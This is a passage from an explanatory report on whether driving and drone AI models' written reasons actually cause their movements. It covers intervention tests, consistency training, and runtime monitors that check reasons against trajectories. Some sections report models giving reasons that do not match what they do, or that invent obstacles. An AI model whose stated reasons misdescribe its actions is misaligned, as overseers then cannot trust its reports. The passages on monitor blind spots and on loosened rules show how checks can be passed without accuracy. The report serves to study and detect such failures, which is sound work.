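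The intervention test reversed this ranking. Nguyen and colleagues took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. The text shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds at 81.9 per cent of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, at 81.4 per cent of steps and 0.43 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" had a larger effect, at 90.4 per cent of steps and 0.85 metres.

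ORION's trajectory therefore depended on the text but not on its meaning. Of the texts the researchers wrote by hand, only the one about accelerating made ORION brake more than usual. If they had compared only the braking text with ORION's usual text, they might have concluded that the model's stated reasons steered the car.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted text. The table shows the average change across seven runs on the same empty road when the researchers inserted different texts.

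| Inserted text | Planned distance over 2 s | Distance driven after 5.9 s |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 0.00 m | −0.6 m |
| Accelerate | +0.08 m | +0.2 m |
| Brake for a pedestrian | −0.35 m | −14.9 m |
| Brake for a car | −0.39 m | −20.1 m |

The researchers compared planned distances in an open-loop test, where the car did not follow the altered plans. They measured the distances driven in a closed-loop test, where the car followed each new plan and the model's next images and speed reflected the result. Slight reductions at every step added up, and the car fell 20 metres behind when only the model's text mentioned another car. The closed-loop changes for the model's own text and for acceleration were small enough to be chance.

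On another empty road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while writing about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers replaced its reasons with text about accelerating, it completed the route every time. The false reasons apparently helped hold the car back, so they were at least partly faithful.

These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads. NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on real driving, and Nguyen and colleagues expect the unfamiliar simulator images to weaken the influence of vision. When they placed obstacles on the road and inserted text describing the road as clear, the text's influence depended on how visually prominent the obstacle was.

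Alpamayo R1, the earlier version, responded three to five times less strongly in the open-loop test. The researchers attribute the difference to the later version's reinforcement learning, which rewarded agreement between reasons and actions. But they also say the later version has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards.

### Tests on recorded drives

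Manalu and colleagues ran open-loop tests on recordings of real driving, using 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 events from the PhysicalAI-AV dataset. They repeated each test with three random seeds. They tested ORION, both versions of Alpamayo, and AutoVLA, which writes its reasons and then its movements as one sequence.

For comparison, they also measured how far each trajectory moved when the cameras went blank. The table gives average changes in metres. In the text columns, the effect of a paraphrase has been subtracted, so a value near zero means the edit moved the trajectory no more than a rewording did.

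| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Decision negated | Cameras blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
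| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | under 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing the decision in it. For ORION, changing the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing the text, which supports the simulator result. Alpamayo R1 responded strongly to only one of the three decision changes, while Alpamayo 1.5 responded to all three.

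The row for Alpamayo 1.5 also shows why deletion alone is a poor test of whether reasons have influence. Removing the model's reasons changed the trajectory no more than paraphrasing them did, but contradicting them moved it by half a metre or more on average. The images and the text probably support the same action in most cases, so the model can do without the text until the two conflict. This is the same problem as with the tree and the lamp post.

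Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasons and actions as weak, because even the largest effect of editing the reasons in Alpamayo 1.5 was about 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a severe comparison, since blanking the cameras hides the road, the traffic and every obstacle from the model, while rewriting a sentence changes a single decision. The same edit moved the end of the planned path by an average of 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which can matter on a road.

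The researchers also erased objects that the models had given as reasons, such as a stopped truck, from the camera frames and let the models write new reasons. They prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. In the cases they tested, the new reasons no longer mentioned the missing object, so the text responded to the images. But the trajectory didn't always match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right around a truck and, after the edit, that it would nudge left, but its planned path stayed about the same.

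In their last test, they edited nothing and checked whether a model that had written that it would go left or right planned a path ending on that side. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes, but Alpamayo 1.5's matched in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo R1's in 59 of 121.

This need not contradict the editing test, in which AutoVLA's decisions had less influence than those of Alpamayo 1.5, because text and motion can agree without one causing the other. If an image of a left-hand bend leads a model both to write "left" and to plan a path to the left, the two will match even if the words have no influence on the path. ORION's high agreement in the simulator could have the same explanation.

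The way the researchers measured direction may also partly explain the Alpamayo models' low scores. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), who developed a monitor to compare text and trajectory during driving, point out in *Drive the Thoughts* that an ordinary curve can look like a lane change in raw coordinates. A car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend could still end up to the right of its original heading.

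### Contradictory reasons in a single scene

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) obtained a different result for Alpamayo 1.5. They tested two driving models, Alpamayo 1.5 and OpenREAD, and two general-purpose vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2, on one real scene in which a car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced each model's reasons with five alternatives: a pedestrian approaching the crossing, a red light that requires emergency braking, aggressive acceleration, a left turn and a right turn.

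If the reasons steered the car, the five trajectories should have spread out. With the camera images available, they stayed bunched together for all four models. The researchers then removed the images and the car's motion history to see whether the text would take over:

| Inputs besides the text | OpenREAD | Alpamayo 1.5 | The two general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and motion history | no effect | no effect | no effect |
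| Images only | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Motion history only | some effect | no effect | unusable trajectories |
| Neither | clear effect | no effect | unusable trajectories |

OpenREAD used the text only when it had no images. Alpamayo 1.5 didn't respond to the text under any condition. Deleting the reasons also left Alpamayo's trajectory unchanged, as long as it had the images and motion history. Chembu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is "functionally decorative" for the driving models' actions. They also call the test an existence proof, which is a fairer description because the test used only one scene.

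The rest of their benchmark is a different and much larger test, with 7,285 questions about causes in driving scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. For 1,000 of these changed situations, the researchers created a reference trajectory. Across 13 models, answer accuracy had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the ordinary trajectories. When the researchers described a changed situation in the prompt, ORION's trajectory stayed essentially the same 98.7 per cent of the time. WiseAD did best, changing its trajectory suitably in 48.7 per cent of cases.

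These results show that a model can answer questions about causes without planning accordingly. The researchers changed the situation described in the prompt but didn't edit the model's chain of thought, so the results don't establish whether the reasons it writes affect its motion.

### Why the results for Alpamayo 1.5 differ

The scene may be one reason, since a green light, an open road and a car already accelerating all support the same action. The images and motion history may therefore have outweighed any text. Nguyen and colleagues used simulator images unlike those in Alpamayo's training, which probably made the text more influential. Manalu and colleagues used hundreds of real events in the format the model was built for, and found an effect of intermediate size.

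The conclusion also depends on how influence is measured. Chembu and colleagues judged whether the plotted curves spread apart, while the other researchers averaged differences in metres over many runs. In the simulator, adding a mention of a car to the text shortened the two-second plan by only 0.39 metres, which would be hard to see on a plot tens of metres long. In the closed-loop test, the same text reduced the distance driven by 20 metres. A single open-loop plot can therefore make an influence look negligible even if it would greatly change a drive.

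Alpamayo's trajectories stayed close together even when the text was the only input left, which is harder to explain. The inserted text may never have reached the trajectory generator in this test, though text clearly did in the other two studies. Feeding a model its own reasons wouldn't reveal such a fault, because the trajectory would stay the same whether or not the text arrived. Researchers also need a positive control, a text already known to change the model's trajectory.

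On balance, the evidence suggests that the reasons Alpamayo 1.5 writes have some influence on its driving. Two independent teams found an effect across many runs, and both compared it with the effect of the model's own text or a paraphrase. But the size of the effect varies with the scene, so an investigator would have to run the test on the recorded images from a particular manoeuvre to find out whether the reasons shaped it.

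### Training a model so that its reasons and actions agree

If written reasons don't reliably steer a model, engineers can try to change its training. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves performance. A model can have one without the other. For example, training on written reasons might make a car better at avoiding fallen trees even if the reasons it writes while driving have no effect on its path.

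Researchers looked for a link between the quality of the written reasons and the quality of the driving in 200 samples from the Alpamayo models, before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether each reason fitted the scene, and the researchers compared the trajectories with those of expert drivers. After reinforcement learning, the model often drove better even when its reasons had stayed the same or got worse, so better driving is not good evidence of better reasons.

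In their own model, the reasoning has three parts: a description of the scene, a justification and a decision such as keeping to the lane or turning right. If the reasons steered the car completely, changing the decision from "keep to the lane" to "turn right" would always produce a right turn, and the images could not restore the original path by another route. This would be too expensive to test throughout training, so the researchers train a second model, Pinocchio, to check five pairs for consistency:

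- the images and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the trajectory
- the justification and the trajectory.

Each pair scores R = 1 if it is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The score for the whole output is the product

F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

so a single inconsistency makes F zero. In practice, Pinocchio estimates the probability that each pair is consistent, and the driving model receives a reward based on those estimates as it learns.

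Foutter and colleagues report that this training improved faithfulness by 4 per cent over an existing method that rewards agreement between reasons and actions, and by 18 per cent over training on trajectory error alone. They describe the model's driving performance as competitive. On artificially edited images of rare situations, the model was 1.6 times as responsive to the changes as a leading existing model.

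But the researchers show why a perfect score wouldn't prove that the reasons steer the car. A model whose reasons fully determine its actions must be consistent, but a consistent model may compute its actions directly from the images and write matching reasons alongside them. ORION's text and speed agreed well too. Models trained this way would still need the intervention test.

Rewarding agreement may also weaken a model's reasoning. Chembu and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9 per cent of their causal questions correctly, compared with 70.6 per cent for Cosmos-Reason2, the general-purpose model they treat as its parent. They suspect that rewarding reasons for matching typical driving made the model worse at reasoning about unusual situations. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from its trajectory, scored only 2.3 percentage points below its parent.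 The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis because they compared the rewards of only three models and retrained none.

### From cars to drones

*Fly as Instructed* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on drones, but it tests the instructions a drone receives. A simulated drone was given pairs of instructions and started from the same position for both. Some pairs differed in meaning, as "pass the tree on the left" and "pass the tree on the right" would. Others gave the same instruction in different words. The drone succeeded on a pair only if it carried out both instructions.

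The drone's model succeeded on 56.4 per cent of the 500 pairs with different meanings, compared with 20.8 per cent for the best competing model. This is evidence that a person's instructions influenced the flight, but not that written reasons did, because the model doesn't write any. A reason is the model's own account of why it acted, and a drone could follow instructions perfectly while giving reasons that had no effect on its path.

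The experiment supports using a paraphrase as a control. The drone carried out 80.6 per cent of single instructions, so if success on each wording were independent, it should have succeeded on both wordings in about 65 per cent of the paraphrased pairs. It did so in 38.2 per cent. The paraphrased instructions may have been harder, but the drone may also have reacted to changes in wording that should have made no difference. If a model that writes reasons had the same weakness, replacing its text could change the flight even when the meaning stayed the same.

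The intervention test would work on a drone with little change. For the *FreeFly-Thinking* model, researchers could replace the reasons before the three markers and compare the new waypoints with the old ones. They should report height separately from horizontal movement, because an average over all three dimensions could hide a change from flying round a tree to flying over it. For *AERMANI-VLM*, they could count how often a contradictory text leads the model to choose another skill. Because the model chooses from a fixed list, the text could make one skill more likely without changing the choice, so they should also record the probability of each skill if it is available.

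The driving results also show that a system's design isn't enough to predict how its written reasons affect its movements. AutoVLA generates its movements directly after its reasons, much as the waypoint markers follow the text in the drone model, yet removing the reasons affected its movements more than changing the decision they contained. The two Alpamayo models have the same basic design, but only the later one responded to every type of contradiction.

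The size of the effect may differ between cars and drones. A road leaves a car few sensible paths, so the images and the current speed often determine most of what it does in the next few seconds. A drone in front of a tree may be able to go left, right or over the top almost equally well. Its written reasons might have more influence when the images don't favour one of these routes. They might have less if the model learned during training to turn towards whichever side has more open space and to describe the choice afterwards. A test with a single tree in the middle of an open field, and text that favours each side in turn, could help to distinguish these two possibilities.

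A conventional controller would make the result harder to interpret. If researchers inserted "the route is clear" into the model's reasons when a real tree was ahead, a controller with its own obstacle sensors could still fly round it. The path would hardly change, although the text might have changed the manoeuvre the language model requested. In the thesis system, the controller gets its obstacles from the language model, so a false statement could also remove the tree from the controller's calculation. Researchers should therefore record the requested manoeuvre, the declared obstacles and the flown path separately, and run the test in simulation before trying it on an aircraft.

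## How can an explanation be checked against what the drone computed?

A sentence about a detour can be right about the turn, wrong about the obstacle and unproven about the cause. A single verdict of true or false would hide these differences, so a useful check starts by taking the sentence apart. An investigator who has the flight record and a working copy of the planner can follow these steps:

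1. Split the sentence into claims that can each be right or wrong independently.
2. Compare each claim about events with the record, and mark it as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
3. Test each claim about causes by running the planner again without the supposed cause. If the software behaves randomly, repeat the runs.
4. List the recorded factors that changed the path in those runs, and count how many of them the sentence mentions.
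5. Keep the supported claims, correct the contradicted ones, and remove or qualify the rest.

### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose the drone in the example record reports, "I turned left to avoid a tree 9 m ahead." This sentence contains four claims: the drone turned left, there was an obstacle 9 metres ahead, the obstacle was a tree, and the obstacle caused the turn.

The left turn matches the record, because the safe waypoint lies to the left of the old course and the setpoint changed to follow it. This is evidence only that the turn was commanded. The investigator would need the positions after 12.50 seconds to confirm that the aircraft flew it.

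The stated distance also matches, since the occupied cells appeared 9 metres ahead. By the time the planner replaced the waypoint, the actual distance had fallen to 8.75 metres, so the investigator should set a tolerance before checking. With a tolerance of half a metre, "9 m" would pass and "12 m" would fail.

The investigator can't verify the word "tree" because the record doesn't include the object's class. If the detector had logged a lamp post there, the record would contradict "tree", and the investigator would know that either the sentence or the detector was wrong.

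Checking the causal claim requires re-runs with the occupied cells marked as free. If the drone then flies straight on, three of the four claims are supported and the score is 0.75. If it still turns left, only two are supported and the score is 0.5.

The score depends partly on how the investigator splits the sentence into claims. Treating "a tree 9 m ahead" as one claim would give two out of three, or 0.67. Separating "turned" from "left" would give four out of five, or 0.8. Anyone comparing two explanations should therefore set the rules for splitting them first.

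The score also gives every claim the same weight. A sentence that was right about the turn, the distance and the tree but wrong about the cause would score 0.75 too, but it would not answer the operator's question. Investigators should report the result for the causal claim separately.

For a single crash, a person can split the sentence by hand. Checking thousands of flights would take software, probably including a language model. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a system in which one model both writes an explanation and extracts the claims from it. Ordinary code checks most claims against the underlying data, but the model itself judges the more abstract ones. To make the model less likely to approve its own mistakes, the developers gave it strict rules and turned off the randomness in its output. The rules may help, but removing randomness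 only makes the model give the same judgement each time, even if that judgement is wrong.

The software also has to compare the drone's sentence with the original log rather than a summary of it. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) distinguishes between being faithful to a structured report of what a software agent did and being faithful to the original trace. If a summary of the drone's log had already changed "occupied cells" to "tree", a sentence that mentioned a tree would match the summary but wouldn't be supported by the log.

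A similar error can occur within a model's own output. Foutter and colleagues used Gemini, a large language model, to label examples of a driving model's reasoning as consistent or inconsistent. They instructed Gemini to compare the driving model's justification with the camera image, and not to use that model's description of the scene as evidence. Otherwise, Gemini could have accepted a false reason for braking because the description mentioned a pedestrian who wasn't there.

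### Correct but incomplete

The share of claims with support is called precision. It has a counterpart, recall, which measures what the sentence leaves out:

precision = supported claims / all claims in the sentence

recall = decisive recorded factors mentioned / all decisive recorded factors

A recorded factor is decisive here if changing it in a re-run, alone or together with others, changes the drone's path.

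Suppose re-runs of another flight show that three factors were decisive: a tree on one side of the route, a lamp post on the other, and a cost weight that made climbing over them score worse than going left. The table compares two explanations, counting the left turn as one claim and each stated cause as another.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "The drone turned left because of a tree." | 2/2 = 1.00 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
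| "The drone turned left because of a tree, a lamp post, the cost of climbing, a parked van and a gust." | 4/6 = 0.67 | 3/3 = 1.00 |

The short sentence is true but leaves out two of the three decisive factors. The long sentence includes all three, but it also lists as causes a van and a gust that had no effect.

The F1 score, used earlier to compare methods of reading logs, combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). It gives the short sentence 0.5 and the long one 0.8. This ranking may not suit every purpose, because a false cause could send a repair team to the wrong part of the aircraft, which may be worse than an omission. It is therefore better to report both precision and recall.

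*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) measured precision (the share of an explanation's claims that are correct) and recall (the share of relevant facts it mentions) for explanations of Formula 1 race strategy. Fixed rules turned the cars' timing data into a complete list of the facts each explanation should cover, such as the laps on which a driver changed tyres. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision of the six general-purpose language models tested, 0.89, but its recall was only 0.46. Claude-sonnet-4-6 had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.84. Claude had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and Grok had the lowest.

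When Santillana asked five models to state every fact the data supported, their average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two improved. Giving a model feedback on its specific errors and omissions may work better. Santillana did this with a smaller model, and that model's precision rose from 0.64 to 0.88.

These results concern facts whose causal role was not tested, because Santillana's rules determined which facts mattered and nobody re-ran a race without a tyre change. The automatic scores correlated only moderately (0.55) with those of another language model, and Santillana left a comparison with human judges for later. For a drone, the list of decisive factors would have to come from re-runs and could include only factors in the record.

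Precision is also a weak test of sentences made from templates. In one of Santillana's tests, a template that stated only facts from the data scored a perfect 1.0. A drone's template could also score 1.0 on the direction and distance of a detour, so only its causal claim would be left to test.

### Testing causal claims automatically

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built software that tests the causal claims in an explanation before showing it to the user. They tried it on agents that play Crafter, a game of exploring, gathering materials and making tools. A language model drafts an explanation of the agent's action and splits it into claims. For each claim that lacks reliable evidence, it plans up to three tests, which change the game's state and run the agent's policy again.

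For example, the draft might say that the agent made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. The software can remove the iron from the game state and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. If it does, the software marks the claim as refuted and removes or rewrites it. If the claim correctly predicts the agent's new action, the software marks it as corroborated. If the test is invalid or its result is unclear, the final explanation must omit the claim or express uncertainty about it.

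The researchers scored each explanation by having a language model use it to make five predictions about what the agent would do in altered situations, then running the agent to check them. Explanations checked by the software led to correct predictions 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent without the checks. When the model was asked to reflect on its own draft instead, the figure was 18 per cent. The explanations without checks still scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, so a reader couldn't have told from the writing that they led to poor predictions.

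The 46 per cent is not the share of statements that were true, and an explanation that makes simple claims may lead to easier predictions. The test also had only 41 scenarios and no drones, but the comparison is good evidence that rerunning the policy finds errors that rereading the explanation misses. For a drone, the equivalent of removing the iron would be to mark the occupied cells as free and rerun the planner or neural network instead of the game agent.

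### Why one re-run is not enough

A single re-run can mislead when the software involves chance. Suppose a drone turns left half the time whether or not a certain obstacle is there. If an investigator runs the planner once with the obstacle and once without, there is a one-in-four chance that the drone will turn left only in the run with the obstacle. The investigator would then wrongly conclude that the obstacle caused the turn.

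Khatiri and colleagues dealt with this randomness in their study of PX4-Avoidance, which covered over 5,000 simulated flights. Their software placed box-shaped obstacles along a drone's mission and repeatedly moved, resized and rotated them to make the flight more difficult. It simulated each layout nine times and favoured those whose paths differed widely. Both the drone's path and its safety could change between runs of the same layout.

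An investigator should therefore compare groups of runs. In an invented example, the drone turns left in 18 of 20 runs with the obstacle and in 1 of 20 without it. The difference is

18/20 − 1/20 = 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85

This is strong evidence that the obstacle makes a left turn more likely, but the estimate is rough because each group had only 20 runs. One standard method, Newcombe's, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.58 to 0.93.

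The result also depends on which outcome the investigator counts. Suppose that with the obstacle the drone goes left 11 times and right 9 times, and without it the drone always flies straight. The obstacle then raises the proportion of runs with a left turn by 0.55, but the proportion with a detour in either direction by 1. It explains why the drone left its route but not why it went left rather than right, since the drone went each way about equally often in these runs.

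If the record includes the random seed, the investigator can rerun the planner with that seed to help show what happened on this flight. Runs with many different seeds show what the drone usually does in this situation. Reusing the seed doesn't make runs with and without an obstacle perfectly comparable, because removing the obstacle may change how many random numbers the planner draws and what it uses each one for.

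Re-running only the planner on a saved map leaves out chance variation in the sensors and the aircraft's motion. Simulating the whole flight includes that variation, but also introduces any differences between the simulator and the real world. For the example record, the investigator could start by re-running the planner on the saved map, then use full simulations to see how sensitive the turn was to small changes in the approach.

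### When the drone wavered

In Khatiri and colleagues' simulations, some drones paused before passing an obstacle. One hovered in a small area for more than three minutes, constantly changing its heading, before it entered an unsafe area between obstacles.

Three of the researchers labelled two sets of flights by hand to find out how often this happened, and settled disagreements by majority vote. They called a flight uncertain if part of its path was erratic or inconsistent, and unsafe if the drone came within 1 metre of an obstacle or flew a clearly risky path 1 to 3 metres away.

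| | New layouts | Layouts from an earlier study |
|---|---|---|
| Flights labelled | 189 | 542 |
| Uncertain | 32 (17%) | 166 (31%) |
| Unsafe | 25 (13%) | 138 (25%) |
| Share of uncertain flights that were unsafe | 16 of 32 (50%) | 123 of 166 (74%) |
| Share of unsafe flights that were uncertain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 123 of 138 (89%) |

The researchers' software searched for difficult layouts, so these percentages don't show how often drones waver in ordinary use. The researchers give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 34 to 66 per cent for the 50 per cent figure, but the uncertainty is larger than that because their formula treats every flight as independent, and many flights shared a layout. The same people judged both safety and uncertainty from the same plots, so one judgement may have influenced the other.

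Giving a single reason can be misleading if the drone wavered. "I turned left to avoid an obstacle" could be accurate about the last turn and have a precision of 1.0, but leave out three minutes of turning back and forth. The investigator should treat the whole episode as the event to explain. A better explanation would be "The drone kept changing direction for three minutes before passing the obstacles on the left." An operator who read that during the flight might take control.

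A steady path doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In the two sets, 36 and 11 per cent of the unsafe flights showed no clear sign of uncertainty. A simple explanation might faithfully describe why a drone flew smoothly into a gap that was too narrow, even though the choice was bad.

Software can detect this kind of wavering during a flight. Khatiri and colleagues trained a neural network to compress and rebuild five-second stretches of heading commands from flights well away from obstacles. When the network rebuilds a new stretch badly, the commands don't resemble normal flight, and the software gives a warning if the error stays high over several stretches. It found 84 per cent of the uncertain flights in one of the two sets, where 90 per cent of its warnings were correct, and 93 per cent in the other, where 96 per cent were correct.

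It was less reliable as a warning of danger, because many uncertain flights ended safely. Only 43 and 74 per cent of the flights it flagged were unsafe. But the first warning came on average 50 and 42 seconds before the drone flew within a metre of an obstacle. A program that writes explanations could use such a warning to report that the drone was uncertain instead of giving a single cause. The method may need changes for other aircraft, since this drone had one forward-facing camera and turned to look around.

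### Timing rules in temporal logic

Some checks can run while the drone is flying. A runtime monitor is a program that checks a stated property as the system operates, and temporal logic is a precise way to write properties that involve time. For example, the rule "a reported avoidance must follow a detection within 0.5 s" becomes

G(avoid → P[0, 0.5] detect)

G means "at every moment", and the arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too". P[0, 0.5] means "at some moment in the previous 0.5 seconds". If the drone in the example record reports an avoidance at 12.50 seconds, the report passes because the occupied cells appeared 0.10 seconds earlier. If the gust were the only earlier event, the monitor would raise an alarm.

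*LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (Ping, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this notation to turn written instructions into drone flight plans. Signal temporal logic applies to measured values that change over time, such as position and speed. The paper's version has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", which all apply forward in time, so it would need another operator, such as P, to express the avoidance rule.

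Rewriting the rule to run forward in time, as "every detection must lead to a reported avoidance within 0.5 seconds", would change its meaning. The new rule would raise an alarm when the drone detected a tree well to the side of its route, which it has no reason to avoid. It would also miss an avoidance reported without any detection, which is the error the original rule should catch.

Developers also have to define "detect" carefully. If it means the moment an obstacle first appears in the map, the monitor will raise a false alarm when the planner waits two seconds before turning. If it means that any obstacle is currently in the map, a drone flying among trees will almost always pass the check. A more useful definition would require an obstacle on the planned route and a link from that obstacle to the new waypoint.

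Signal temporal logic can also measure by how much a claim is true or false. Suppose the claim is that a drone stayed at least 2 metres from a tree. The margin is the smallest value of d − 2 during the flight, where d is the distance to the tree in metres. If the closest approach was 1.7 metres, the margin is −0.3, so the claim is false by 30 centimetres. A positive margin would show how much farther than 2 metres the drone stayed from the tree.

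*AURORA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such margins to check simulations of drones and road traffic. Language models set up the simulations from written requests, such as tracking a bus with a drone and sending a warning to a car. In one version of the system, every run finished without a software error, yet 34 to 58 per cent, depending on the language model, failed at least one requirement. Adding monitoring and automatic repairs reduced this to 14 to 36 per cent.

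Some of the repairs worked by relaxing the requirement, so a pass meant only that the run met the final conditions. A drone's monitor could have the same problem. If someone changed 0.5 seconds to 5 seconds in its rule to stop frequent alarms, more reports would pass without becoming more accurate. The monitor should save the exact rule with each result.

Even a well-written timing rule doesn't test causation. In the example record, the avoidance report would pass whether the occupied cells or the gust caused the turn, because the cells appeared at the right time.

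### Monitoring reasons against trajectories

When a model writes its reasons before the vehicle moves, a monitor can compare the movement described in the text with the trajectory. Yu and colleagues published such a runtime monitor for self-driving cars in August 2026. They tested it on 150 pairs of written reasons and planned trajectories recorded from Alpamayo 1.5 in a driving simulator.

They first judged whether each written reason was good enough to serve as a standard for the trajectory. It had to fit the scene, describe a safe manoeuvre and make logical sense. A third of the reasons failed, usually because they misdescribed the scene. One gave a vehicle directly ahead as the reason for keeping a distance, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Of the reasons for staying in lane, 61 of 75 were reliable, compared with only 16 of 42 for changing lanes.

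Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 did not match the trajectory. The researchers compared three ways of finding these mismatches automatically. The first converts the text and the trajectory into standard labels, such as "turn left", and checks whether they agree. The second gives the text and the car's planned positions and speeds to an AI judge, which rates their agreement from 1 to 5. Ratings of 1 or 2 raise an alarm. The third, which was the most accurate, also gives the judge the car's distance from the centre of its lane.

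The lane information helps on bends. In one example, the car planned to nudge left around a rubbish bin on a road that curved right. Its planned path ended 6.58 metres to the right of its original heading, so the judge given only positions and speeds wrongly flagged the text as a mismatch. Relative to the lane, the path moved left as the text described, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

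The table gives the results for the reliable texts, using the middle run of three for each AI judge.

| Evidence | Judge | Mismatches found, out of 26 | False alarms, out of 74 | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard labels | none | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Positions and speeds | Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | not measured |
| Lane position added | Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | not measured |
| Lane position added | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
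| Lane position added | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Lane position added | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

Alpamayo makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds. Jev, which outputs a rating without writing any text, is almost fast enough to match that, but it raised 22 false alarms. DeepSeek was more accurate but took 3.75 seconds. A drone flying at 5 metres per second would travel about 19 metres in that time.

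False alarms would be a bigger problem if mismatches were rarer than in this test. If only 10 of 1,000 plans were mismatched, Opus would find about 8 of the mismatches and raise about 54 false alarms, at the error rates in the table. A drone making ten plans a second would make 1,000 in less than two minutes.

One remedy is to wait for two alarms in a row. On 92 pairs with enough earlier plans, this raised the share of Qwen's alarms that were correct from 58 to 88 per cent, but lowered the share of mismatches it found from 88 to 60 per cent.

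Some of the errors came from reading the text too literally. Qwen rejected "stop" because the car was still moving forward at a few centimetres per second. Others came from missing evidence. Checking "keep distance to the vehicle ahead" requires the gap between the vehicles, but the judge received only the motion of the car behind. In one case, Qwen treated slight acceleration as a sign that the gap was closing, although the human annotators considered the plan consistent and safe.

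Mismatched trajectories were more often unsafe. The researchers judged 7 of the 26 to be unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. The lane-based monitor flagged all 7 unsafe mismatches with every judge. The 2 unsafe trajectories that matched show a limit of checking for agreement, since a car can describe an action that seems safe and then carry it out dangerously.

The evidence has other limits. One annotator labelled most of the pairs, and a second checked only ten. People removed the unreliable reasons before the monitor received them, which a working system would have to do automatically. The researchers tested recorded plans, so the results don't show whether acting on an alarm would make driving safer.

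A drone has no lane, so its monitor would need another reference, and a natural choice is the route the drone would have flown without the obstacle. Suppose that route bends 40 degrees to the right, and the drone turns only 15 degrees right to pass a tree on the left. It has gone left of its route even though its compass heading moved right. The monitor would also need the tree's position to check "passed the tree on the left", and the heights of the drone and the tree to check "flew over it".

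Showing that the written reason produced the movement requires the intervention test described earlier, because the text could match the trajectory even if the drone moved for a different reason.

### Asking the model follow-up questions

A weaker but much easier check is to ask the model more questions. After the explanation "I turned left because of a tree", an operator could ask what the drone would have done without the tree, or why it didn't go right. If the model answers that the drone would have turned left anyway, that conflicts with the explanation, and at least one of the two needs correcting.

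In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) tested Video-LLaMA2, a model that answers questions about videos. They chose four driving scenes, asked the model to explain each one, and then asked causal, contrastive and counterfactual questions. The model answered correctly in three scenes. In the fourth, its first explanation was wrong, and it could not give a good answer to the contrastive question that followed.

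The researchers argue that an explanation is faithful if the model also answers these harder questions correctly. But Video-LLaMA2 described recorded traffic and did not drive the cars, so even perfect answers couldn't show why a car slowed down or turned. They could show only that the model understood the scene and answered consistently. The test also used only four scenes, chosen by the researchers, which is too few to estimate an error rate.

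In a discussion of medical diagnosis in the same paper, Atakishiyev and colleagues are more cautious. They say that asking a language model to justify its answer can't guarantee that the justification is the real reason. This also applies to follow-up answers, because the model produces them in the same way.

For the earlier flight over an open field, a language model could answer any number of questions consistently with the false story about the bird. Its answers could be that the drone would have flown straight on without the bird, and that the drone went left because the bird was moving right. None of these answers would match what the planner computed.

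Follow-up questions are more useful when their answers can be tested. If the answer is "I would have flown straight on without the tree", the investigator can remove the tree from the planner's map and re-run the planner. If the planner still turns left, the answer is wrong, even if it is consistent with the other answers.

### What no check on the record can catch

Every check that uses the flight record depends on what the drone saved. Suppose the planner also reads the battery level and plans a route home when the charge is low, but the developers never logged that input. The investigator re-runs the planner with its default setting of a full battery. The planner turns left with the occupied cells in place, as it did in flight, and continues straight when they are removed, so the claim that the obstacle caused the turn passes the check. But on the real flight, the low battery might have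 made the drone turn left for home even without the obstacle.

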